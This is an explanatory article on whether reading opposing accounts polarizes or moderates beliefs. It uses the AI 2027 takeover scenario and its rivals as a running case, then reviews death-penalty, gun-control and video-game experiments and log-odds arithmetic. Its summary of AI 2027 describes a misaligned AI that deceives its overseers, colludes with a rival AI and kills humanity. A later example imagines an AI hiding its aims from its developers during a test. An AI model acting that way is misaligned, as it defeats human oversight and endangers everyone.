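# Whether exposure to opposing narratives polarizes or moderates beliefs

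## What would count as polarizing or moderating a reader?

Belief polarization occurs when people who already disagree move further apart. The term usually applies when both sides have seen the same information, which one might expect to bring them together. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have studied it since the late 1970s, mostly using political topics such as the death penalty, and they disagree about how common it is.

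The question now arises for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers have published takeover scenarios, detailed stories in which AI systems take control from humans. Others have written counter-scenarios, stories of a different AI future that reply to a takeover scenario or can be read as rivals to one. If a doubtful reader and an alarmed reader read both kinds, whether they end up closer together depends on how people respond to opposing accounts and on what "closer" means.

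### AI 2027 and the replies to it

The best-known takeover scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its main authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, worked out the plot one period at a time, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, say that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

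In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research while a Chinese rival trails a few months behind. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that can match the best human programmers, and by December it has one that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In between, some of its researchers find signs that a model named Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals other than those its makers wrote down. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor to serve Agent-4's goals. That successor wins the government's trust and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the system they build together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and humans stay in control.

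The AI Futures Project invited disagreement with its scenario, offering $2,500 on its *About Us* page for a high-quality alternative. The people who replied disputed quite different parts of the story.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sets aside the scenario's dates, though he expects slower progress. He objects that its leading AI acquires enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though medicine in the same story cures cancer and ageing by 2029. By then, he argues, defenders could have filtered air, tests that detect an infection within hours, software with almost no exploitable bugs in critical places, and personal AI assistants that help their users resist manipulation. He roughly estimates that the measures against airborne disease might together cut transmission by a factor of 10 to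 20. A biological attack would still be extremely dangerous, but a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI from trying one.

*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* keeps most of the technical assumptions of AI 2027 but changes the politics. A trade war drains investment from AI companies. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their own factory to keep China from seizing it. Nobody can then get enough chips to train much larger models, and by the end of 2027 a new "AI winter", a period of stalled progress, is approaching. The piece presents this future as a "semi-plausible" alternative, rather than the most likely one, for people who think the events of AI 2027 are inevitable.

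Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went through AI 2027 section by section in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, speaking only for himself. He expects events to unfold slightly more slowly and much more chaotically, with several companies tied for the lead and a more formidable China. He expects the same outcome, but he puts the loss of human control mostly in 2028 instead of late 2027, and he finds only the race ending realistic.

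Someone who reads AI 2027 and then Harms has therefore read two accounts that agree on whether AI systems will take over but conflict on whether a single American company will hold a clear lead. *The future of AI* offers a sharper contrast on the pace of progress, in one of five scenarios published for policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In this "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good training data, and in one of its two endings, a last gigantic training run brings only modest gains. The scenario was not written as an answer to AI 2027, but a reader can use it as one.

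### Four outcomes

Take the claim that AI systems will seize control from humans before 2035. A sceptic gives it a probability of 5%, and a worried reader gives it 40%. The probability a person gives to a claim is that person's credence in it. Both now read AI 2027 and a counter-scenario. Compared with what would have happened had they read neither, there are four possibilities:

- Polarization: they end further apart. The sceptic drops to 3%, for example, and the worried reader rises to 50%.
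- Moderation: they end closer together, say at 10% and 30%.
- Parallel updating: both move in the direction of the evidence by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays.
- No change: both end where they would have been anyway.

Polarization has attracted the most attention, partly because psychologists can readily explain it by biased assimilation, the tendency to rate evidence as better when it supports what one already believes. Parallel updating is easy to overlook. For example, two people who both become more worried after reading the same story may still disagree as much as they did before.

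An average over all readers can hide both polarization and moderation. If the sceptic's credence falls from 5% to 1% while the worried reader's rises from 40% to 44%, the mean stays at 22.5%. A survey that reported only the mean would show no effect, even though the two readers had polarized. Researchers therefore have to record each reader's starting credence.

They also have to specify which claim they mean, because AI 2027 makes many. A reader persuaded by Buterin might still expect superhuman AI in 2027 but doubt that it could kill everyone. A reader persuaded by the Taiwan story might expect takeover later, but think it just as likely as before once the chips arrive. Even the date in the title is easy to misread. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians, the dates by which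 they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

### Credence, attitude and dislike

An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, as distinct from what that person thinks is true. People can share an attitude while holding different beliefs. In their replies to AI 2027, for example, Buterin and Harms disagree about whether a superintelligent AI could easily wipe out humanity, but both want to slow its development. They would agree on a questionnaire about policy but would probably give very different answers to one about the probability of extinction.

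In another case, Kokotajlo's team proposed in July 2026 that the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The team strongly favours this scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, but does not expect it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. A reader might come to share the preference, the forecast, both or neither, and researchers who asked only "do you agree with this scenario?" could not tell these readers apart.

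Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing group, as distinct from disagreement with it. Stories can increase it through their characters. In the race ending of AI 2027, the public dismisses the people who warn about AI as "Luddites and ideologues" shortly before events prove them right. The "Optimistic" timeline has Gary Marcus, a real critic of claims about AI, insisting that systems are mere "stochastic parrots" when they already match people at most desk work. Someone could finish either story with an unchanged credence but a lower opinion of the people it makes look foolish. To detect that, researchers have to ask separately how readers feel about the other camp.

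### Why a comparison group is needed

Suppose researchers question sceptics and worried readers in spring, give them both scenarios, and question them again in summer. The average gap between the camps grows from 35 to 41 percentage points. Among similar people who read neither scenario, it grows from 35 to 43 points, perhaps because AI news in those months alarmed the worried more than the sceptics. Reading both scenarios would then count as moderating, even though the gap grew, because it left the gap two points narrower than not reading them.

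Chance can make readers seem more moderate when their beliefs haven't changed. People selected for extreme answers tend to give somewhat milder ones the second time, because their first answers were extreme partly because of luck or mood. Two extreme camps will therefore seem to move closer together even if nobody reads anything. An unexposed group selected the same way shows the same drift, so researchers can subtract it to isolate the effect of the reading.

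The researchers also need to decide at random who reads, because people who would choose to spend an evening on AI 2027 presumably differ from those who would not, in interest and perhaps in how readily they change their minds. If the researchers compare only people who read both texts with people who read neither, they cannot separate the effect of the takeover scenario from that of the reply. To do that, they need two more groups, one that reads only the scenario and one that reads only the reply.

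### When equal updating looks like polarization

With a good comparison group in place there remains the choice of scale. The standard account of how evidence should change a credence is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1:19. In odds form the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose both readers learn that an AI system concealed its aims from its developers in a careful test. Both judge this result twice as probable if the takeover claim is true, so their likelihood ratio is 2.

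The sceptic's odds go from 1:19 to 2:19, raising their probability from 5% to about 9.5%. The worried reader's odds go from 2:3 to 4:3, raising theirs from 40% to about 57%. The gap between them grows from 35 percentage points to about 48, even though both correctly applied Bayes' rule to the same evidence with the same likelihood ratio.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

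log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

On a scale of the natural logarithm of the odds, the sceptic moves from −2.94 to −2.25 and the worried reader from −0.41 to 0.29. Both rise by 0.69, the logarithm of 2, so the distance between them stays at 2.54.

Percentage points do not always exaggerate disagreement. With other starting points, or with evidence against the claim, they make the same equal updating look like moderation:

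| Credences before | Likelihood ratio | Credences after | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 40% | 2 | 9.5% and 57% | 35 → 48 | 2.54 → 2.54 |
| 60% and 95% | 2 | 75% and 97% | 35 → 22 | 2.54 → 2.54 |
| 5% and 40% | 1/2 | 2.6% and 25% | 35 → 22 | 2.54 → 2.54 |

A given piece of evidence moves a credence by more percentage points near the middle of the scale than near 0% or 100%. This matters especially for AI risk, because a sceptic's credence may be close to zero and so have little room to fall.

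The log-odds scale is better for judging whether two people responded to evidence in the same way, but percentage points still matter for what they will do. For example, a treaty that costs one unit and prevents a loss of two units if the takeover claim is true is worth signing for anyone whose credence is above 50%. A sceptic at 5% and a worried reader at 40% would both reject it. If evidence doubles each reader's odds, they move to 9.5% and 57%, so they now disagree about the treaty even though they updated equally.

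If the sceptic becomes more sceptical and the worried reader more worried, the gap between them grows in both percentage points and log-odds. When both move in the same direction, whether the gap has grown or shrunk can depend on the scale. If the sceptic goes from 5% to 15% and the worried reader from 40% to 50%, the gap stays at 35 points, but the log-odds gap shrinks from 2.54 to 1.73. This is because the sceptic has moved as if the evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, and the worried reader as if it had one of 1.5. Readers who trust a source to different degrees can differ in this way.

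A scenario is harder to score as evidence than a laboratory result, since someone could have written it whatever the future holds. A reader can weigh its data and argument, and perhaps the fact that informed people find such a course plausible. Harms makes a similar distinction when he calls the numerical forecasts the best part of AI 2027 and treats the story as a way to grasp them intuitively. The likelihood ratio of 2 is thus an assumption made to keep the arithmetic clear, not an estimate of how much evidence AI 2027 provides.

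Another drawback of log-odds is that they are infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers have to adjust or drop the answers of respondents who claim to be certain. Log-odds also can't be used for attitudes, because a person who marks 6 out of 7 for support of a policy has not stated a probability, and there is no rule for how far an argument ought to move that mark. Someone already at 7 cannot move up, however persuasive the argument, and this ceiling can make a gap seem to close.

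## Did the 1979 death penalty experiment show that mixed evidence polarizes?

The belief that balanced evidence polarizes people comes largely from one experiment with 48 American students. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other suggesting that it does not. Each side rated the study it agreed with more highly and said it had become more convinced of its view. Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded that showing both sides the same evidence may widen their disagreement.

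Other researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern in the ratings. The conclusion about polarization is much weaker, because Lord and colleagues asked participants how much their opinions had changed instead of comparing their opinions before and after the reading.

### What the students did

Guess and Coppock describe the procedure in detail in the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. Lord and colleagues first surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class. Three questions were about capital punishment: whether the student favoured it, whether it had a deterrent effect, and whether the research supported the student's view. They then picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents who held strong views and gave consistent answers to the three questions.

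Each participant read a card giving the result of one study, then rated on scales from −8 to 8 how their attitude to the death penalty and belief in deterrence had changed. A second card described how the researchers had done the study and what critics had said about it. Participants rated how well the researchers had done their work and how convincing the evidence was, explained these ratings in writing, and reported again how their views had changed. They then repeated these steps with a study that had found the opposite.

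Lord and colleagues had made up both studies. One followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states that had the death penalty with states that did not. They varied which method went with which result, so the state comparison supported the death penalty for some participants and counted against it for others. Participants tended to approve of a method when it produced the answer they favoured and to find fault with it when it did not.

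Guess and Coppock later gave their own participants a version of the state comparison that shows what these materials were like. Two fictitious researchers, Palmer and Crandall, compare ten pairs of neighbouring states and find that the state with the death penalty has the higher murder rate in eight of them. Critics object that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result. Palmer and Crandall reply that they have tried ten others and found the same pattern in seven. Readers can therefore adopt the objection or the reply, depending on whether they dislike or like the finding.

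### Biased ratings and reported shifts

On average, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and the opposing study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. Ratings of how convincing the evidence was followed the same pattern. Lord and colleagues measured biased assimilation as this association between people's prior views and their ratings of the evidence.

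Opponents of the death penalty rated even the study that supported their side slightly below zero for quality and close to zero (0.1) for how convincing it was. So they did not accept confirming evidence at face value, although Lord and colleagues described people as apt to do so. They seem to have been critical of both studies, though much more so of the one that contradicted their view.

Later experiments support that reading. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), two of whom had worked on the 1979 experiment, proposed a remedy in *Considering the opposite*. They traced several biases of judgement to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their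 beliefs, and tested whether prompting people to consider them would make their judgements fairer.

The evidence for polarization came from participants' own reports of how their views had changed. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Supporters also said their belief in its deterrent effect had grown by 1.4 points, while opponents said theirs had fallen by 1.8.

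The reported shifts were different when participants had seen only the results. After reading on one card that the death penalty deters murder, supporters reported a shift of +1.3 and opponents one of +0.4. After reading on another that it does not, supporters reported −0.7 and opponents −0.9. Both groups reported moving toward each result, but they moved further toward the one they liked, so over the two cards together they moved slightly apart (+0.6 against −0.5).

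After reading about the studies' methods and criticisms, participants reported moving away from unwelcome evidence. Opponents of the death penalty reported a shift of −0.9 after reading the full study in favour of deterrence, and supporters reported a shift of +0.7 after reading the full study against deterrence. The extra detail may have given each side grounds for dismissing the study it disliked.

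### The same result in 2014

The 1979 experiment used only 48 students at one university, so its result could have been a fluke. Guess and Coppock checked this with 118 people recruited online in 2014, 50 supporters and 68 opponents of the death penalty. These participants read the two conflicting studies in the original format and answered questions with the original wording. When Guess and Coppock analysed the answers as Lord and colleagues had, they found the same pattern.

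| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating: pro-deterrence study minus anti-deterrence study | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |
| Convincingness rating: pro-deterrence study minus anti-deterrence study | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.10 | −2.22 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.58 | −3.06 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters | +1.4 | −1.8 | +2.76 | −3.46 |

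The ratings were about equally biased in both years, but the reported changes were nearly twice as large in 2014. Guess and Coppock suggest this may be partly because their participants moved a slider on a screen, while the Stanford students presumably wrote down a number.

In 1979, both supporters and opponents reported moving towards each result when they had seen only the results cards, but this did not recur in 2014. Opponents in 2014 reported moving slightly away from the death penalty (−0.44) just after reading that it works, and supporters reported moving slightly towards it (+0.22) just after reading that it does not. Both groups thus reported hardening their views before they had read any criticism.

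### Two separate faults

Guess and Coppock accept the 1979 data but reject the conclusion. They identify two separate flaws in the design, and a study can fix either one without fixing the other.

One fault is that Lord and colleagues relied on self-reported change, asking people after the reading how their views had changed. They had asked about the death penalty in the classroom survey but did not repeat the question at the end, so they could not measure change by comparing each person's answers before and after the reading. In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999), a review of this literature, the political scientists Gerber and Green point out that people ordinarily mean measured change when they speak of opinions changing.

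The other fault is the lack of a control group. All 48 students read both studies, so we can't tell how their views would have changed if they had only thought about the death penalty. Thinking about a subject may be enough to make opinions more extreme. *Extremity and Political Ideology in Effecting Change Versus Resistance* (Barber, 2012) describes a 1975 experiment in which Tesser and Cowan gave people a few adjectives about an imaginary person and asked how likeable that person was. Half the participants then thought about the person for 90 seconds while the others did unrelated problems. The ratings of those who had thought about the person became more extreme, though they had learned nothing new.

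The Stanford students had to think hard about the topic, because they judged each study and defended their judgements in writing. Kuhn and Lao (1996) argue in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that such engagement, rather than the new evidence, changes attitudes in experiments of this kind. If they are right, some participants might have hardened their views just as much by writing an essay on capital punishment without reading any studies. A good control group would therefore have to think about the death penalty for as long as the other participants, without reading the research.

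Self-reports may exaggerate polarization, but replacing them with before-and-after answers may conceal it unless there is a control group. Lord and colleagues chose people with strong views, whose second answers would probably have drifted towards the middle anyway, and without a control group that drift looks like moderation.

Among Guess and Coppock's 118 participants, self-reports and before-and-after answers gave different results, and Guess and Coppock regard both as misleading. When they instead compared people randomly assigned to read different mixtures of studies, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved in the direction of the evidence, whichever measure they used.

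### Studies that asked the same question twice

Several teams had already corrected the first fault. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies in which participants read opposing essays on capital punishment or affirmative action. Participants gave strongly biased ratings, and those who read about capital punishment reported polarization, especially if they had started with extreme views. When the researchers asked for opinions before and after participants read the essays, the polarization did not appear.

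On affirmative action, participants did not even report polarization, although their ratings of the evidence were biased there too. People can therefore rate evidence in their own favour without the two camps feeling that they have moved apart. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, explain that some participants reported becoming more extreme and others more moderate, and the two groups balanced out. Miller and colleagues had no convincing explanation for this, but suggested that participants knew fewer of the detailed arguments about affirmative action beforehand, so more of them learned something from the essays.

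Miller and colleagues also checked whether the attitude changes people reported showed up in their essays on the death penalty. Someone who had truly come to favour it more would presumably write a more forceful essay. Participants who reported becoming more extreme did not write especially strong essays, although those who reported becoming less extreme did write relatively weak ones.

Munro and Ditto found a similar split in 1997 with scientific evidence for and against stereotypes about homosexuality. According to Gerber and Green, participants in Munro and Ditto's two experiments reported changes in their beliefs consistent with polarization, but a direct comparison of their beliefs before and after showed no polarization.

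The clearest case comes from a larger study on a different topic. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Greitemeyer (2014) asked 662 students how violent video games affect aggression, on a scale from −5 (strongly decrease it) to +5 (strongly increase it). He classed the 397 who thought games increase aggression as believers and the other 265 as sceptics. Everyone then read summaries of two invented studies. One was an experiment with 273 people, in which those who played a violent game behaved more aggressively afterwards. The other was an online survey of 465 teenagers, which found no link between violent games and aggression, either at the time or six months later.

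The ratings were again biased. On a scale from 1 to 7, believers rated the study that found an effect 4.71 and the other 3.21, while sceptics rated them 3.36 and 4.15. When asked how their belief had changed, believers said they had become slightly more convinced that games cause aggression (+0.12), and sceptics said slightly less (−0.20).

Their actual answers moved closer together, and Greitemeyer describes the increase in the gap between the two camps as "perceived but not real". Believers' average fell from 2.42 to 2.02, while sceptics' rose from −0.97 to −0.65. The gap therefore shrank from 3.39 points to 2.67, even though both camps reported growing more certain of their side.

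The change that participants reported also did not predict their measured change. The correlation between the two was 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The true relation may be stronger, because a single question measures a belief only roughly, and rough measurement weakens correlations. But if the two questions were measuring the same thing, one would expect some sign of a relation with 662 participants.

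Greitemeyer's result is much better evidence that self-reports of attitude change are unreliable than that mixed evidence moderates beliefs. He had no control group, and he sorted people into camps by the same question he later used to measure their change. He notes that the usual drift towards milder answers could explain why the camps moved closer together. But that drift would not explain why participants reported becoming more extreme when their answers had become milder.

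### Has before-and-after measurement ever found polarization?

Guess and Coppock state that no replication of the 1979 experiment using the direct measure has found attitude polarization. They cite five replications, including those by Miller, Munro and Ditto, and Kuhn and Lao. Their claim fairly describes the general pattern but is slightly too strong.

The clearest counterexample is a 1995 capital punishment study by Pomerantz and others, which Guess and Coppock do not list. Gerber and Green contrast it with Miller's work because it measured opinions directly and found polarization. It dealt with the same topic as the study by Lord and colleagues and bears on the same question, so it counts against the statement even if it was not a replication.

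Kuhn and Lao count a shift as genuine polarization only when someone moves from a moderate position to an extreme one. They would rather call a shift from neutral to moderate "articulating a position". They conclude that genuine polarization is "a real but infrequent outcome" of seeing mixed evidence. Benoît and Dubra nevertheless count Kuhn and Lao's work among the studies that find polarization when people describe their own change but not when researchers compare earlier and later answers.

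These two accounts can both be right if one describes individuals and the other describes groups. Suppose that 10 of 100 participants become more extreme, 10 become more moderate, and 80 do not change. Ten people have then polarized, but the average distance between the camps may be the same as before. Kuhn and Lao's result is therefore a reason to think that mixed evidence makes some people more extreme, but it does not support the claim that such evidence usually increases the distance between camps.

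Gerber and Green found only two further studies that seemed to confirm polarization with direct measures, and neither closely resembled the 1979 experiment. In both, each participant read evidence on one side only. In Liberman and Chaiken (1992), women read a report that coffee either does or does not promote a breast disease. Among those who read that it does, both coffee drinkers and non-drinkers became more worried, but the non-drinkers' worry increased more. Non-drinkers who read that coffee does not cause the disease also became more convinced that it does. Batson (1975) showed people a fictitious report that archaeologists had disproved the Resurrection. Among those who accepted the report as factual, the 11 Christian believers became somewhat firmer in their faith and the 8 non-believers became more sceptical, but these groups were very small.

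More recent studies that measured attitudes before and after reading have not found a single pattern. Barber measured attitudes to abortion rights, gun control, tax increases and environmental protection before and after people read statements on both sides. In all four studies, how extreme a person's attitude was at the start predicted how it changed, but not in the same way each time. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), researchers gave 187 undergraduates information either for or against the death penalty. Students who initially opposed it became less opposed, while those who favoured it did not change significantly. Each student read only one side, so the study did not test mixed evidence, and the change among opponents may again partly reflect a drift towards milder answers.

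The before-and-after studies suggest that some people, and occasionally whole groups, polarize. Because they lack control groups, the studies are weak evidence of how often mixed evidence moderates beliefs. They also provide little evidence about lasting effects. Gerber and Green observe that the experiments reporting polarization questioned people immediately after they had read the material, so nobody knows whether the change would have lasted through a week of reflection or a conversation with a friend.

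### Why people report changes that their answers do not show

Benoît and Dubra write that it is not altogether clear how to interpret the discrepancy between answers to the two kinds of question. Several explanations are plausible, and they may all be partly true.

To report accurately how a view has changed, people have to recall their earlier view, work out their present one, and compare the two. It is much easier to judge whether the reading seemed to support their side, and Greitemeyer's data fit the idea that participants did this instead. The more they favoured the study that found an effect over the one that did not, the more convinced of the effect they said they had become (a correlation of 0.19), but this preference had practically no relation to how their answers changed (0.02). Miller and colleagues also found that biased ratings went together with reported change. People who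 report a shift may therefore largely be restating their verdict on the evidence.

The procedure also invites people to report a shift. Lord and colleagues asked participants four times, once after each card, how their views had changed. Participants could answer zero, but someone who has just been asked to study evidence carefully may feel that some change is expected. Greitemeyer did not check whether his participants had guessed what he was testing, and he accepts that he does not know the extent of such effects in his study.

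A more charitable explanation is that people can become surer of a position without changing it. A supporter who marks "very much in favour" both times cannot show greater confidence on that scale, but might truthfully report feeling more strongly. This could matter a lot in an experiment that selects people with strong views. It cannot be the full explanation, because Greitemeyer's believers began at 2.42 on a scale that ran to 5 and moved toward the middle, although they had plenty of room to move outward. Asking people how probable a claim is would also make growing certainty easier to detect, since someone who becomes surer that the claim is false should give it a lower probability.

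Before-and-after questions can also hide real changes in belief, in either direction, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent. Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving some days between the two questions, or by randomly assigning people to different readings and comparing only their final answers.

### Readers who feel confirmed

Suppose a sceptic who gives AI takeover a probability of 5% and a worried reader who gives it 40% both finish *AI 2027* and say that it confirmed what they already thought. An observer couldn't tell from this whether the scenario had polarized them. The sceptic could say it after falling to 3%, staying at 5%, or even rising to 7% while finding the plot far-fetched, and the worried reader's credence could likewise have moved in either direction or not at all.

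Both remarks suggest biased assimilation. Each reader found more to agree with in the passages that suited their view, such as the rapid progress for one and the convenient plot turns for the other. Greitemeyer's students did the same with two short summaries, yet their answers ended closer together than they began. A long, vivid story may not affect people exactly as a paragraph about a survey does. But studies of capital punishment, stereotypes and video games have found a mismatch between reported and measured change, so readers' testimonials would be poor evidence of polarization over AI too.

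In Miller's essays, people who said their views had hardened wrote much as one would have expected anyway, whereas people who said their views had softened wrote less forcefully. Reports of softening may therefore deserve more weight than reports of hardening. If that holds for scenarios, a worried reader who says a counter-scenario shook his confidence has probably told us more than one who says it confirmed his fears.

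## Can people judge unwelcome evidence harshly and still be moved by it?

In experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, supporters and opponents of a policy both tended to move towards the evidence they were given, even when it counted against their side. They can do this while rating the unwelcome evidence as weak. Lord and colleagues had expected biased ratings to go together with polarization, but how people rate a study's quality is separate from how far it changes their minds.

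### Supporters and opponents given the same evidence

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock surveyed Americans about their views, invited them back, randomly assigned what each person read or watched, and asked for their views again.

The gun control experiment took place in June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people. A third of them saw no evidence. The others saw graphs, attributed to two invented researchers, in which states with stricter gun laws had either lower or higher rates of gun deaths and assaults.

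In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people (the corrected number in the article's *Errata*) watched two videos online. Some saw two in favour of raising the wage, some two against, and some one of each. A placebo group watched videos about mundane details of state wage law.

In the death penalty experiment, Guess and Coppock reused the 1979 materials and added studies with inconclusive results. Each of the 686 participants read two invented studies, in one of six combinations. One group of 118 people repeated the 1979 procedure, with its biased ratings.

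The table shows how much each kind of evidence changed the average answer. The gun control figures compare people who saw evidence with people who saw none. The other figures compare people who saw two items on the same side with people who saw one on each side.

| Question | Supporters, evidence for the policy | Supporters, evidence against | Opponents, evidence for | Opponents, evidence against |
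|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours stricter gun laws (percentage points) | +1 | −7 | +2 | −3 |
| Preferred minimum wage (dollars an hour) | +1.40 | −1.70 | +0.60 | −0.70 |
| Believes the death penalty reduces crime (7-point scale) | +0.24 | −0.72 | +0.62 | −0.40 |
| Supports the death penalty (7-point scale) | +0.03 | −0.65 | +0.15 | −0.08 |

Every figure in the table shows a shift in the direction of the evidence. Across all their measures, Guess and Coppock found such a shift in 23 of 24 estimates, though only 11 were clearly distinguishable from zero. The exception was tiny and came from an index of gun policies that hardly moved in either camp.

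Supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved almost equally in their beliefs about whether it reduces crime. In both groups, people who read two favourable studies ended about one point higher than people who read two unfavourable ones. The same comparison for support of the death penalty itself gives a difference of 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among opponents. Opponents may have come to think that executions deter murder while still believing them wrong, which could explain why the studies had less effect on their support.

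The most direct evidence on the effect of opposing accounts comes from people who saw both sides. Watching one video for and one against, rather than the placebo videos, raised the preferred minimum wage by about 60 cents among opponents and 49 cents among supporters. Seeing two conflicting studies, rather than two inconclusive ones, raised belief in deterrence by 0.30 points among opponents and 0.28 among supporters. In both cases, opponents and supporters changed their views in the same direction and by similar amounts.

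The matching numbers make these comparisons look more precise than they are. The 0.28 for death penalty supporters could be due to chance, and the wage figures may partly reflect the amounts the presenters happened to name. Opinions also varied more among people who watched the two older presenters disagree than in the placebo group. Guess and Coppock point out that this could happen without any backfire, if everyone moved with the information but some moved further.

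### People who care more

Theories of motivated reasoning, which hold that people reason towards the conclusions they want, predict that people with strong views will resist the most. Guess and Coppock therefore looked separately at people whose first answers were in the top or bottom quarter. Two videos against a higher minimum wage lowered this group's preferred wage by $1.54, compared with $1.01 among everyone else. Two videos in favour raised it by $0.71, compared with $1.73. So people with extreme views changed their minds, though not always as much as others.

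Participants rated the importance of the issue only in the gun control experiment. Evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by 16 percentage points among people who rated the issue as moderately important, but by only 1 point among the 1,283 who rated it as highly important. Caring more about the issue seems to have made people less responsive to the evidence, without increasing their support for stricter laws.

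The only hint of a backfire came from the people who cared least. After seeing evidence against gun control, they moved slightly towards it on the index of gun policies, but away from it when asked directly about stricter laws. The result on the index was weak and disappeared after correcting for the number of comparisons. A few people may still have reacted against the evidence without it showing in the average.

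### Rating a study as poor and learning from it

Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks it 80% likely that executions deter murder. She believes that half the studies on the subject are sound, that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that an unsound one gets it 50% of the time. She then reads a study that finds no deterrence.

Given what she believes, a sound study would probably not have found this. She therefore lowers the probability that the study is sound from 50% to 34%. But the study may still be sound, so she also lowers her confidence in deterrence from 80% to 63%.

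An opponent makes the same assumptions about research but starts with a credence of 20% in deterrence. The finding is what he expected, so he raises the probability that the study is sound to 60%. His credence in deterrence falls to about 10%. The two now disagree about the quality of the study, but both gave its result the same likelihood ratio for deterrence, 3/7, so their log-odds fell by the same amount.

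A low rating can weaken a study's effect without reversing it. If the supporter had thought almost all such studies were unsound, the result would hardly have changed her belief. It would have strengthened her belief in deterrence only if she had thought a negative finding was more likely when executions deter murder than when they don't.

### How general and how lasting are these effects?

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) uses 23 survey experiments to argue that the same pattern holds across many political issues. He finds that an opinion article, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding typically moves people by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). Young and old people, and Democrats and Republicans, move in the direction of the information by similar amounts. He argues that theorists who predict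 backlash confuse disliking a message with not being persuaded by it.

Coppock accepts that information moves some groups more than others. He claims more firmly that it does not move one group in the direction it supports and another in the opposite direction. He found no such case in his experiments, although he thinks it has probably happened elsewhere.

In one of Coppock's own examples, he and two colleagues had people read a 1,000-word article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. In an online sample, it raised support by 1.13 points on a 7-point scale among Republicans and by 0.54 among Democrats. Coppock treats this as persuasion in parallel, because the effects were in the same direction and broadly similar. But Republicans already favoured the tax more, so the article polarized its readers, widening the gap between the parties by about 0.6 points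 even though neither moved away from Paul's proposal.

The effects also fade. Coppock finds that, on average, between a third and a half of the original effect remains after ten days. He followed people for longer in only one study, where the effect did not shrink further between day 10 and day 30. Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* reports a similar average from 18 experiments, with about half the effect left after ten days. He also found that new information had more lasting effects than messages that only framed an issue differently.

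People usually encounter more than one message, but repeated exposure is much harder to study. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of a short article or video clip could last up to a week. They concluded that measuring how the effects of repeated exposure to partisan media accumulate would take an unrealistic number of participants.

### The case for motivated scepticism

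Taber and Lodge drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). They asked students to judge arguments about gun control or affirmative action. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent longer reading opposing arguments and put more effort into criticizing them. This is good evidence that people are harder on arguments they dislike.

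Their evidence for polarization is weaker. In a separate task, students chose what to read from sources such as the National Rifle Association and Citizens Against Handguns, and their attitudes became more extreme. But they mostly chose sources on their own side. If everyone moved towards what they had read, the two sides would move apart even if nobody reacted against an opposing argument. Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) randomly varied how much unwelcome information people saw. Small amounts had no clear effect, and Guess and Coppock report that large amounts moved people in the direction of the information.

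The bias in people's ratings is well established. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments involving more than 18,000 participants. In each, as in the 1979 experiment, people judged information that was identical except for whether it suited their politics.

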